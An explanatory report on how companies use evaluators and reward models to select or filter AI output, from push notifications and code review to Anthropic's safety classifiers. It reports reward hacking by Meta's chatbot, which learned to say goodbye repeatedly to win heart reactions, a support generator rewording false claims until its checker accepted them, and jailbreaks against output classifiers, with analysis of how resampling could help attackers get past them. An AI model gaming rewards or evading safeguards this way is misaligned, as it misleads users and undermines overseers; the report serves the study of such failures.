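Nextdoor and Chai both ran live tests in which some users got the evaluator and others did not. Few companies have published that comparison since. Most later reports compare a whole new pipeline with whatever it replaced, and these comparisons vary in quality. In a randomised test, chance decides who gets the new system, so other differences between the groups should average out. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Some companies state a result without saying how they measured it.

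### Push notifications at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, sends notifications that invite users to watch a particular video. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes them. One model turns the video's frames and speech into a written description. A fine-tuned generator with 8 billion parameters then uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspense or practical advice.

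The evaluator, a pairwise reward model with 324 million parameters, estimates the probability that one notification will get a higher click rate than another. Kuaishou collected the training pairs by sending different notifications for the same video to small groups of users, so that a creator's popularity could not distort the comparison. As at Nextdoor, the reward model can veto a new notification. Kuaishou keeps the existing one, written by the much larger DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), if the reward model predicts that it will get a higher click rate.

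In a live A/B test that Kuaishou ran over several days, the new text replaced the old in 85.2% of the machine-written notifications sent. Click rates rose by 14.08% on the replaced notifications and by 4.026% across the whole pool, including notifications written by people. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%. The paper gives no margins of error.

The test changed the generator and the evaluator together, so we can't tell from it how much the reward model contributed. The generator probably mattered a great deal. Kuaishou's previous upgrade, to DeepSeek V3, raised click rates by 4.33% and daily users by 0.052%, apparently without a reward model. Fine-tuning the new generator also raised the share of videos for which the reward model preferred a new notification from 44% to 83%.

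Kuaishou chose its evaluator for its performance in live traffic. A version with 710 million parameters predicted the winner in 73.77% of test pairs and a smaller version in 73.58%, but the smaller one increased clicks more when deployed. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but a mistake loses more clicks when the two click rates are far apart. This may explain the result, because the smaller model was slightly better on the easiest quarter of pairs, presumably those with the largest gaps.

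Bie and colleagues also explored training the generator on the reward but decided against it for now. Users click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a generator trained on clicks can learn to add such details whether or not they are true. Selection has the same bias because the reward model, as the paper describes it, compares two texts without access to the video's description. But selection can only favour false details that the generator already writes, which limits the damage.

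### Advertising text at Meta

At Meta, the evaluator helps to produce candidates but does not make the final choice. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe the process:

1. A general-purpose language model writes five variants of a text by a human author.
2. A ranking model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests, puts them in order.
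3. The language model reads the ranking, describes what the better variants have in common and writes five more.
4. The ranking model orders all ten, and the best one goes to human reviewers.

The system runs this process many times in parallel. The texts that pass review enter a live test alongside human-written ones. Each text gets an equal share of the first batch of messages, and the texts most likely to be the best get larger shares of later batches.

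| Test | Size | Human texts | AI texts | Best AI text against best human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 5.1 million | 10 | 40 | +45.1% |
| Push notification | 2.7 million | 3 | 10 | +46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 2.1 million | 7 | 25 | +36.2% |

The tests measured engagement, such as opening the email. They were large enough that such big gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. However, comparing the best of 40 texts with the best of 10 favours the larger group. If AI and human texts came from the same normal distribution, the best of 40 would average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 would average 1.54. The six best emails in the first test were all AI-written, but that would happen 24% of the time if the ranking were random.

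Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human-written one, and at least two of those 22 were written by humans, so at least half of the AI-written emails were no better than the human average. Much of the gain seems to come from cheaply producing many varied texts and testing them all, which is still useful to an advertiser whose staff would not write 40 versions.

The ranking model was poor at predicting the winner. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the email that did best was 19th in its ranking. Six emails beat the best human-written one. None of these were in the model's top ten, but five were in its top 30. Lee and colleagues present the top-30 result as evidence that the model is useful for drawing up a list to test, but a random choice of 30 would include at least five of the six 22% of the time.

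This may be too harsh a test, because the ranking model had already picked the AI texts, and good candidates are harder to tell apart once the weak ones are gone. Meta did not include a group of AI texts chosen without the ranking model, which would have shown what the model contributed.

An offline experiment gives some support for the ranking model. Lee and colleagues trained two ranking models on separate sets of past tests, then used one to guide the generator and the other to score the results. One round of refinement raised the score by 0.355 points, which is equivalent to the refined text winning almost 59% of comparisons with the unrefined text. After three rounds the gain was only 0.160, a clear case of over-optimisation, so Meta uses a single round.

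The live test limits the harm from the ranking model's mistakes, since a weak text loses most of its traffic after the first batch. In a simulation based on the first email test, shifting traffic this way cut the engagement lost to weak texts by 65% compared with equal shares. The method suits a message that goes to millions of people, but it can't choose a chatbot's reply, which only one person will read. Lee and colleagues report no data on purchases, so the emails that people opened most may not be the ones that led to the most purchases.

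### Training the generator on the reward instead

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to train the generator of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users give about one reply in 1,000 a heart, called a Love reaction. The reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, learned to predict these reactions from a million examples.

Han and colleagues first checked whether the scores predicted live behaviour. For ten versions of the chatbot's model, they averaged the scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average with changes in Love reactions in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. A score this predictive can help a company decide which version to release. The correlation is weaker evidence that the reward model could pick the best of four replies for one user, because averaging over thousands of prompts cancels out errors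 that would matter in a single choice. Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly on Love reactions, so the correlation might not hold for a model that had learned to exploit the score.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on the Love score. Each version learned from replies selected by best-of-4 during training, then answered at least a million prompts in a randomised test.

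| Weight on Love score | Love reactions in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for both gains. Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The true margin is probably wider, so the 9.7% gain could be due to chance, though the 28% gain is much more secure.

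The growing number of goodbyes is reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly and the generator learned to write them. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's continuation label had the opposite flaw, because it counted the last reply before a user left as bad.

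A reward model that was used to train the generator should add less when it also selects replies, as with DeepMind's Sparrow. It can still block individual replies, and a different evaluator could add more. For example, Meta's Love model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so a separate fact check could catch errors that the training did nothing to prevent.

Selection is also easier to adjust, because training needs another run for every new weight, and each of Meta's runs took 256 high-end GPUs one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours. Best-of-4 selection can make any kind of reply at most four times as common, which limits the damage it can do. Here that limit would be 2.9% of replies containing "bye", about the same as in the most heavily trained version, so selecting with the Love model could have been just as harmful.

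### Code review

In automated code review, a generator reads a proposed code change and writes comments on possible faults. An evaluator then decides which comments the programmer sees. This filtering matters because programmers soon ignore a tool that is often wrong. If the evaluator rejects every comment, showing nothing is fairly safe because human reviewers usually read the code as well.

Three companies have published figures. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) covers a tool from the software company Atlassian, and *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) covers one at Uber.

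| System | Generator | Evaluator | Comments acted on | Same for human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitsAI-CR | Fine-tuned Doubao model | Second fine-tuned Doubao model | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| RovoDev | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini fact check, then a small trained classifier | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| uReview | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini-high, with a threshold for each type of comment | 65% | 51% |

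The companies measured these rates differently, so readers can't use the table to rank the tools. ByteDance and Atlassian checked whether the programmer later changed the code in question, which can happen for unrelated reasons.

Uber ran its tool five more times on the finished code and counted a comment as addressed if none of the runs produced it again. This could overstate the tool's success when a comment was a random mistake. If the tool makes a certain false complaint in one run out of five, there is a 33% chance that none of the five reruns will repeat it, and Uber would then count the complaint as addressed even though nobody had fixed anything. Uber's figure for human comments comes from audits with a stricter test, which also required the programmer to agree that the comment pointed out a bug. Engineers who interacted with the tool marked 75% of its comments as useful, but Uber's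 page doesn't include the number of engineers who left ratings. Uber has published no comparison with and without the filter, so its report is the company's own account and not a test of whether the filter helps.

ByteDance gives the clearest account of what a filter removes. On 1,397 code samples, 767 of them with a known fault, the precision and recall that Sun and colleagues report imply these counts:

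| | Correct comments | Wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 349 | 263 |
| After the filter | 305 | 160 |
| Removed | 44 (13%) | 103 (39%) |

The filter removes more than twice as many wrong comments as correct ones, yet a third of the comments that remain are wrong. A language model judged which comments were correct, so the counts depend on that model's accuracy.

In live use, ByteDance's staff labelled samples of comments each week. Over 18 weeks, improvements to the generator's rules and training data raised the share of correct comments before filtering from 27.9% to 62.6%, a gain of about 35 percentage points. The filter then added about 12 points, bringing the share to a peak of 75%.

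ByteDance also found a faster way to run the filter. Each check took 31 seconds when the filter wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A filter trained to give the verdict first and the reasons afterwards took 1.7 seconds, because the system needed only the first token. On a separate set of 400 samples, the verdict-first filter also had higher precision, at 77% against 66%, though it rejected more correct comments.

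Atlassian's evidence comes from non-randomised comparisons. Code changes that received a comment from the tool took a median of 14.35 hours to merge, compared with 20.73 hours for the rest, and drew 36% fewer human comments. But the tool and its filters determined which changes got comments, so the changes in the two groups may have differed in size or difficulty. A second analysis, covering 77 weeks, found that merge times and human comments both fell after most teams began using the tool. Other developments at the company could have contributed, and fewer human comments could also mean that reviewers were paying less attention. Both analyses concern the whole tool rather than its filters alone.

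Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested the filters offline by checking how often the tool's comments matched those of human reviewers. They report that the trained classifier improved this match by 15 percentage points and that the fact check made little difference. The first result can't be right as stated, because they also report that 13% of the generated comments matched a human one before filtering and only 4% did afterwards. Removing the classifier could not have lowered a 4% match rate by 15 points.

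Atlassian explains on its blog that it trained the classifier on comments and whether the programmer then changed the code, and set the threshold by A/B testing. When the tool spread from a few code repositories to all of them, the share of comments acted on fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the classifier on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. The share stayed steady when the company replaced the generator, GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is encouraging because Iyengar's tests on programs showed that an evaluator's error rates can change with the generator. However, the share covers only posted comments, so it would not show whether the classifier had started to reject more good ones.

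### Customer support

A support chatbot usually searches a company's help articles and writes an answer from them. The main risk is a hallucination, meaning a claim the articles don't support.

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two checks that the delivery company DoorDash uses in its chatbot for couriers. The first measures how closely an answer resembles the relevant article. If the resemblance is too weak, a language model checks the answer for unsupported claims, policy violations and inconsistency with the conversation. When an answer is rejected, the system tries again or passes the courier to a human agent. DoorDash had tried a more sophisticated evaluator but found it too slow and expensive.

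This cascade saves money, but an answer that copies an article with one number wrong, such as the shop assistant's 60-day refund promise, may pass the first check and never reach the second.

Jia and colleagues state that the checks reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. They don't give the original rates, the period or the method of counting. A fall from 10% to 1% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% are both reductions of 90%, but the first would make a much bigger difference to couriers.

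DoorDash later reported the same percentage reduction from a change to the generator. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, suspected that raw logs and events in the prompt were confusing the chatbot, so they replaced them with a short structured summary of the case. Hallucinations fell by 90% in simulated conversations. The team writes that the result carried over to live use but doesn't give the live figures. The two reductions may start from different rates, so comparing them doesn't show which approach works better. Cleaning up the prompt does avoid the delay of a retry.

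Intercom, which sells a support chatbot called Fin, has published a more detailed test. In the design from *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (Parfenov, 2025), the evaluator lists the unsupported sentences and what is wrong with them. The generator then uses this feedback to rewrite the answer. After three failed rounds, the question goes to a person.

Parfenov ran the method on 148 answers known to contain hallucinations. It removed the hallucination in 75% of cases and passed 19% to a person. In the remaining 6%, the generator reworded the false claim and the evaluator accepted it. A drawback of giving feedback instead of sampling a new answer is that the feedback can help the generator find wording that the evaluator accepts.

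The test probably overstates the method's success, because Intercom found some of the 148 examples with its own hallucination checker. Errors that the checker can't detect would be underrepresented. All the examples were bad answers, so the test doesn't measure how often the evaluator rejects good ones. These false rejects could outnumber correct rejects. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination and the evaluator flagged 94% of those and 5% of good answers, about five out of six flagged answers would be good.

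The extra delay may do less harm in customer support than in companion chat. According to The Experimentation Edge, a podcast that interviewed an Intercom scientist, the company deliberately slowed Fin down and positive feedback went up, perhaps because a short wait suggests the system is doing real work. Intercom has also moved part of the task into training. Fin's product page describes its current generator as "Trained to minimize hallucination at the source".

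### Why published reports favour successes

| Deployment | Comparison | Type of evidence | Evaluator's own effect measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGen | New pipeline and old pipeline | Randomised test | Not in live use |
| Meta's advertising system | AI texts and human texts | Randomised test | No |
| Meta AI | Three training weights | Randomised test | No selection at serving time |
| BitsAI-CR | Comments before and after filtering | Labelled samples | Yes, for correctness |
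| RovoDev | Changes with and without comments, and a before-and-after analysis | Not randomised | Offline, with inconsistent figures |
| uReview | Human comments | Company statement | No |
| DoorDash's checks | Not described | Company statement | Claimed, without a method |
| Fin | Known bad answers before and after | Offline test | Yes, but only on bad answers |

In every case, the company's own staff or co-authors wrote the report. A team whose evaluator made no difference will probably remove it and has little reason to write about it. Companies may also publish successes to attract staff or customers. DoorDash's account of its checks appears on its careers site, next to job advertisements, and Atlassian and Intercom sell the products they describe. Intercom charges US$0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, according to Intercom's *Was that helpful?*, and the share of conversations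 resolved is also its main measure of how well Fin works. A customer who leaves with a convincing wrong answer could count as a success on that measure.

Selective publication also inflates reported effects. Suppose many companies test pipelines that truly raise clicks by 1%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and publish only statistically significant gains. About one test in six would be published, and the average published gain would be 2.5%, two and a half times the true gain, even if every company reported its result honestly.

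Choosing which figure to highlight has a similar effect. ByteDance's 75% is the peak of a weekly series, and its 26.7% is for the final week and for Go, the programming language for which its tool was most developed. Atlassian's 38.7% covers less than a week in July 2025.

Failures appear in these reports mostly as steps towards a system that worked. For instance, Lee and colleagues report that their ranking model's top-ranked candidate performed poorly, but their paper's main result is a 45.1% gain. Nextdoor's account of its push notifications is a rare exception, because every version the company tried did worse than the existing text.

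A company that already scores every output could often make the missing comparison with little extra work. It could turn the filter off for a small random group of users and publish the difference in results, along with the number of good outputs that the filter rejected. Intercom's scientist called A/B testing the only gold standard for AI, and the podcast's notes mention "do no harm" testing on every change. A live test of the hallucination checker may therefore exist, but Parfenov's article reports only the offline one.

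## Output classifiers as safeguards at AI laboratories

AI laboratories also use evaluators to prevent rare but serious harm, such as a chatbot helping someone make a chemical weapon. These evaluators, called output classifiers, usually score a single answer as the generator produces it, rather than ranking several candidates. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For a 200-token answer, with the speeds assumed earlier, this compares with best-of-N as follows:

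| | Best-of-4 | One answer with a streaming classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | Four | One, or part of one |
| First text appears | After 4.6 seconds | After about 0.5 seconds |
| If every answer would be harmful | The user gets the one with the highest score | The user gets a refusal or another model's answer |

In the API of Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, a stopped answer ends with a notice that usually names the policy area. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or rephrase the request that caused the refusal, or the refusals will continue.

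### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system of this kind. One classifier reads the user's request and a second reads the answer. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to detect harmful content, including content obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

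Real examples of people seeking help with weapons are scarce, so the researchers generated their training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless text from contractors.

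The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because without them a classifier might learn to block every mention of chemistry. Written rules also make the system easy to update, since researchers can add a category and generate new data instead of waiting for real attacks. However, artificial requests may differ from what users write, and the successor paper suggests that more realistic data could improve the classifiers.

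### Scoring an unfinished answer

An ordinary reward model scores a finished text. Anthropic's output classifier instead estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, each answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the classifier has to predict that label from every partial version of the text:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ L(y, p_t)

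Here p_t is the estimate after token t, and L is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. The first term, weighted by λ, continues to train the classifier on ordinary text prediction, which helps to prevent overfitting.

At serving time, a single high estimate ends the answer, even if later ones would have been low. The training therefore gradually replaces p_t with the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.05. The losses for these estimates add up to 1.02. Replacing the fourth estimate with the highest so far, 0.60, raises the total to 1.88. In a long answer, an early false alarm increases the loss at every later token, just as it would prevent a user from seeing the rest of the answer.

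### How well the first version worked

Sharma and colleagues report results for two systems in their abstract. People attacked the first, a prototype, by hand. The researchers ran automated tests on the second, a later version that refused far fewer requests.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme to test the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards.

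None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine did so for more than six questions. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across several reports. One report at first looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the system rather than in the classifiers.

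The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which would have made it unusable as a product. A filter that strict blocks many attacks just by refusing so many requests of any kind.

The later version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers. Its main results come from three separate measurements:

| Measure | Result | Test |
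|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers | 5,681 attempts, using techniques left out of the training data |
| Additional refusals | 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website |
| Additional computation | 23.7% | Estimated from token costs on a sample of real requests |

All the jailbreak attempts concerned the same ten questions, and the researchers also used their collection of attacks to set the thresholds, so the 95% may be somewhat too high. The increase in refusals was 19 in 5,000 conversations. It was larger for chemistry questions, where harmless users are most likely to resemble harmful ones.

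The paper also separates the effect of the classifiers from that of safety training, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% after safety training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. Most operators leave out this comparison. Here it covers only attacks that people had designed for this system.

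### Why small refusal rates matter

When attacks are rare, most refusals affect harmless users. Suppose ten conversations in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A system that blocks 95% of them and raises the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points stops nine or ten attacks and refuses about 3,800 harmless conversations. Cutting the increase to 0.05 percentage points would reduce the number of harmless conversations refused to about 500.

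The researchers argue that a safeguard can be useful without blocking every answer, because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified model, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The argument is much weaker if the attacker can retry each step or if one jailbreak works on all of them. That is why the bounty programme looked for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

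### Cheap checks first

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in three stages. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This made the system harder to defeat, but the safeguards needed 50% more computation.

They then added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The smaller classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it doesn't refuse anything itself. It needs about a third as much compute for the same amount of text, but it processes ten times as much text, so it accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, and further savings had to come from this first check.

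The final version uses a probe for that check. A probe is a weighted sum of the generator's internal states, which the system has already computed to write the answer. In the paper's example with Google's Gemma models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter generator needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

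A probe that reads unfinished text is difficult to train because harmful and harmless answers can begin with the same words. If half the answers with a certain opening are harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to estimate a 50% chance of harm at that opening, although the opening itself is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by exp(z_t), where z_t is the probe's raw score, and divide by the sum of these weights. If the scores for three tokens are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss.

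They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, one score of 8 among fifteen scores of −4 gives an average of −3.25, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. The score of 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

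final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than the two classifiers did, which suggests that their mistakes differed more.

### Results for the newer versions

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight weapons questions.

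| System | Safeguard's computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

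The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about 32%. Two of the other systems refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, where the system scored live requests without acting on them, so the test doesn't show how users would have responded to refusals.

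The evidence that the final version is harder to defeat is weaker, because few attacks succeeded. Even if the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest design, a split at least as favourable as 1 against 13 would occur about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

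No version has a perfect record. In tests of the oldest design, four attacks drew answers to every question, with half the detail of the unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds nothing therefore shows that attacks are hard to find, but some may still exist.

### What laboratories deploy now

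Anthropic still uses this design, but flagged requests are no longer always refused. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. If they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

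The 5% is far higher than the 0.05% in the earlier trial, partly because one session can contain many requests. The classifiers also covered much more, and at launch they flagged most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not the requests looked dangerous.

Anthropic has since tightened the system and then loosened it. It suspended access to the model and restored it in July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in over 99% of cases, this classifier blocks the technique that had led to US export controls on the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false rejects.

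Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity, then a trained classifier and the probe together determine whether it is blocked. The classifiers triggered consistently throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. They trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November model also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

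According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems from 2025 also start with a fast classifier that determines whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, runs only on content that does.

Some evaluators rate answers without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. This takes little extra compute, as with LaMDA's ratings of its own replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate would be far too high for refusing requests, since it would affect 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, but it is more acceptable for choosing which conversations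 to examine more closely.

### Answering again after a block

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how outside developers can have a different model answer a blocked request. Developers can let Anthropic choose the replacement or name up to three models to try in order. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the replacement model continues from the text the user has already seen. If the classifier blocks the request before any text appears, the user waits for both the failed attempt and the replacement's answer. For some policy areas, Anthropic recommends no replacement, so the request stays refused.

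The system could instead draw another answer from the same model. The argument for this is that it would spare harmless users many refusals. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects 1% of harmless answers and wrongly accepts 1% of harmful ones, each draw is independent, and the generator always complies with a harmful request:

| Draws allowed | Harmless user gets a refusal | Attacker gets a harmful answer |
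|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 4 | Practically never | 3.9% |
| 16 | Practically never | 15% |

The second draw removes almost all the unnecessary refusals. Further draws help harmless users very little but keep improving the attacker's chances, so one extra draw is probably enough if resampling is worth doing at all.

Even that benefit depends on the classifier having blocked the answer because of its particular wording. If it blocked the answer because of the request, the next answer will probably be blocked too. According to Anthropic's documentation, sending a blocked request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal, so the gain for harmless users may be much smaller than in the table.

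Redrawing an answer only after a block adds little extra generation. A system that blocks 0.05% of requests and redraws once generates at most 0.05% more answers, whereas best-of-4 generates 300% more. Delay is the larger drawback, because replacing a bad answer without the user noticing means giving up streaming for everyone.

The main problem with automatic resampling is that it would give the classifier more chances to accept a harmful output by mistake. Attackers can already retry by hand, but each retry counts against their usage limits and leaves another flagged request for the company to notice. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests in areas such as biology, where it measures few false positives, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Automatic resampling would give attackers some of those retries within a single request.

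Switching to a less capable model avoids much of this risk, because a harmful answer that gets through should be less useful to an attacker. Users with harmless requests still get an answer, though possibly a worse one. After a switch, Anthropic's system usually sends the rest of the conversation to the replacement model for about an hour, so one false reject can leave a biologist with the weaker model for later requests too.
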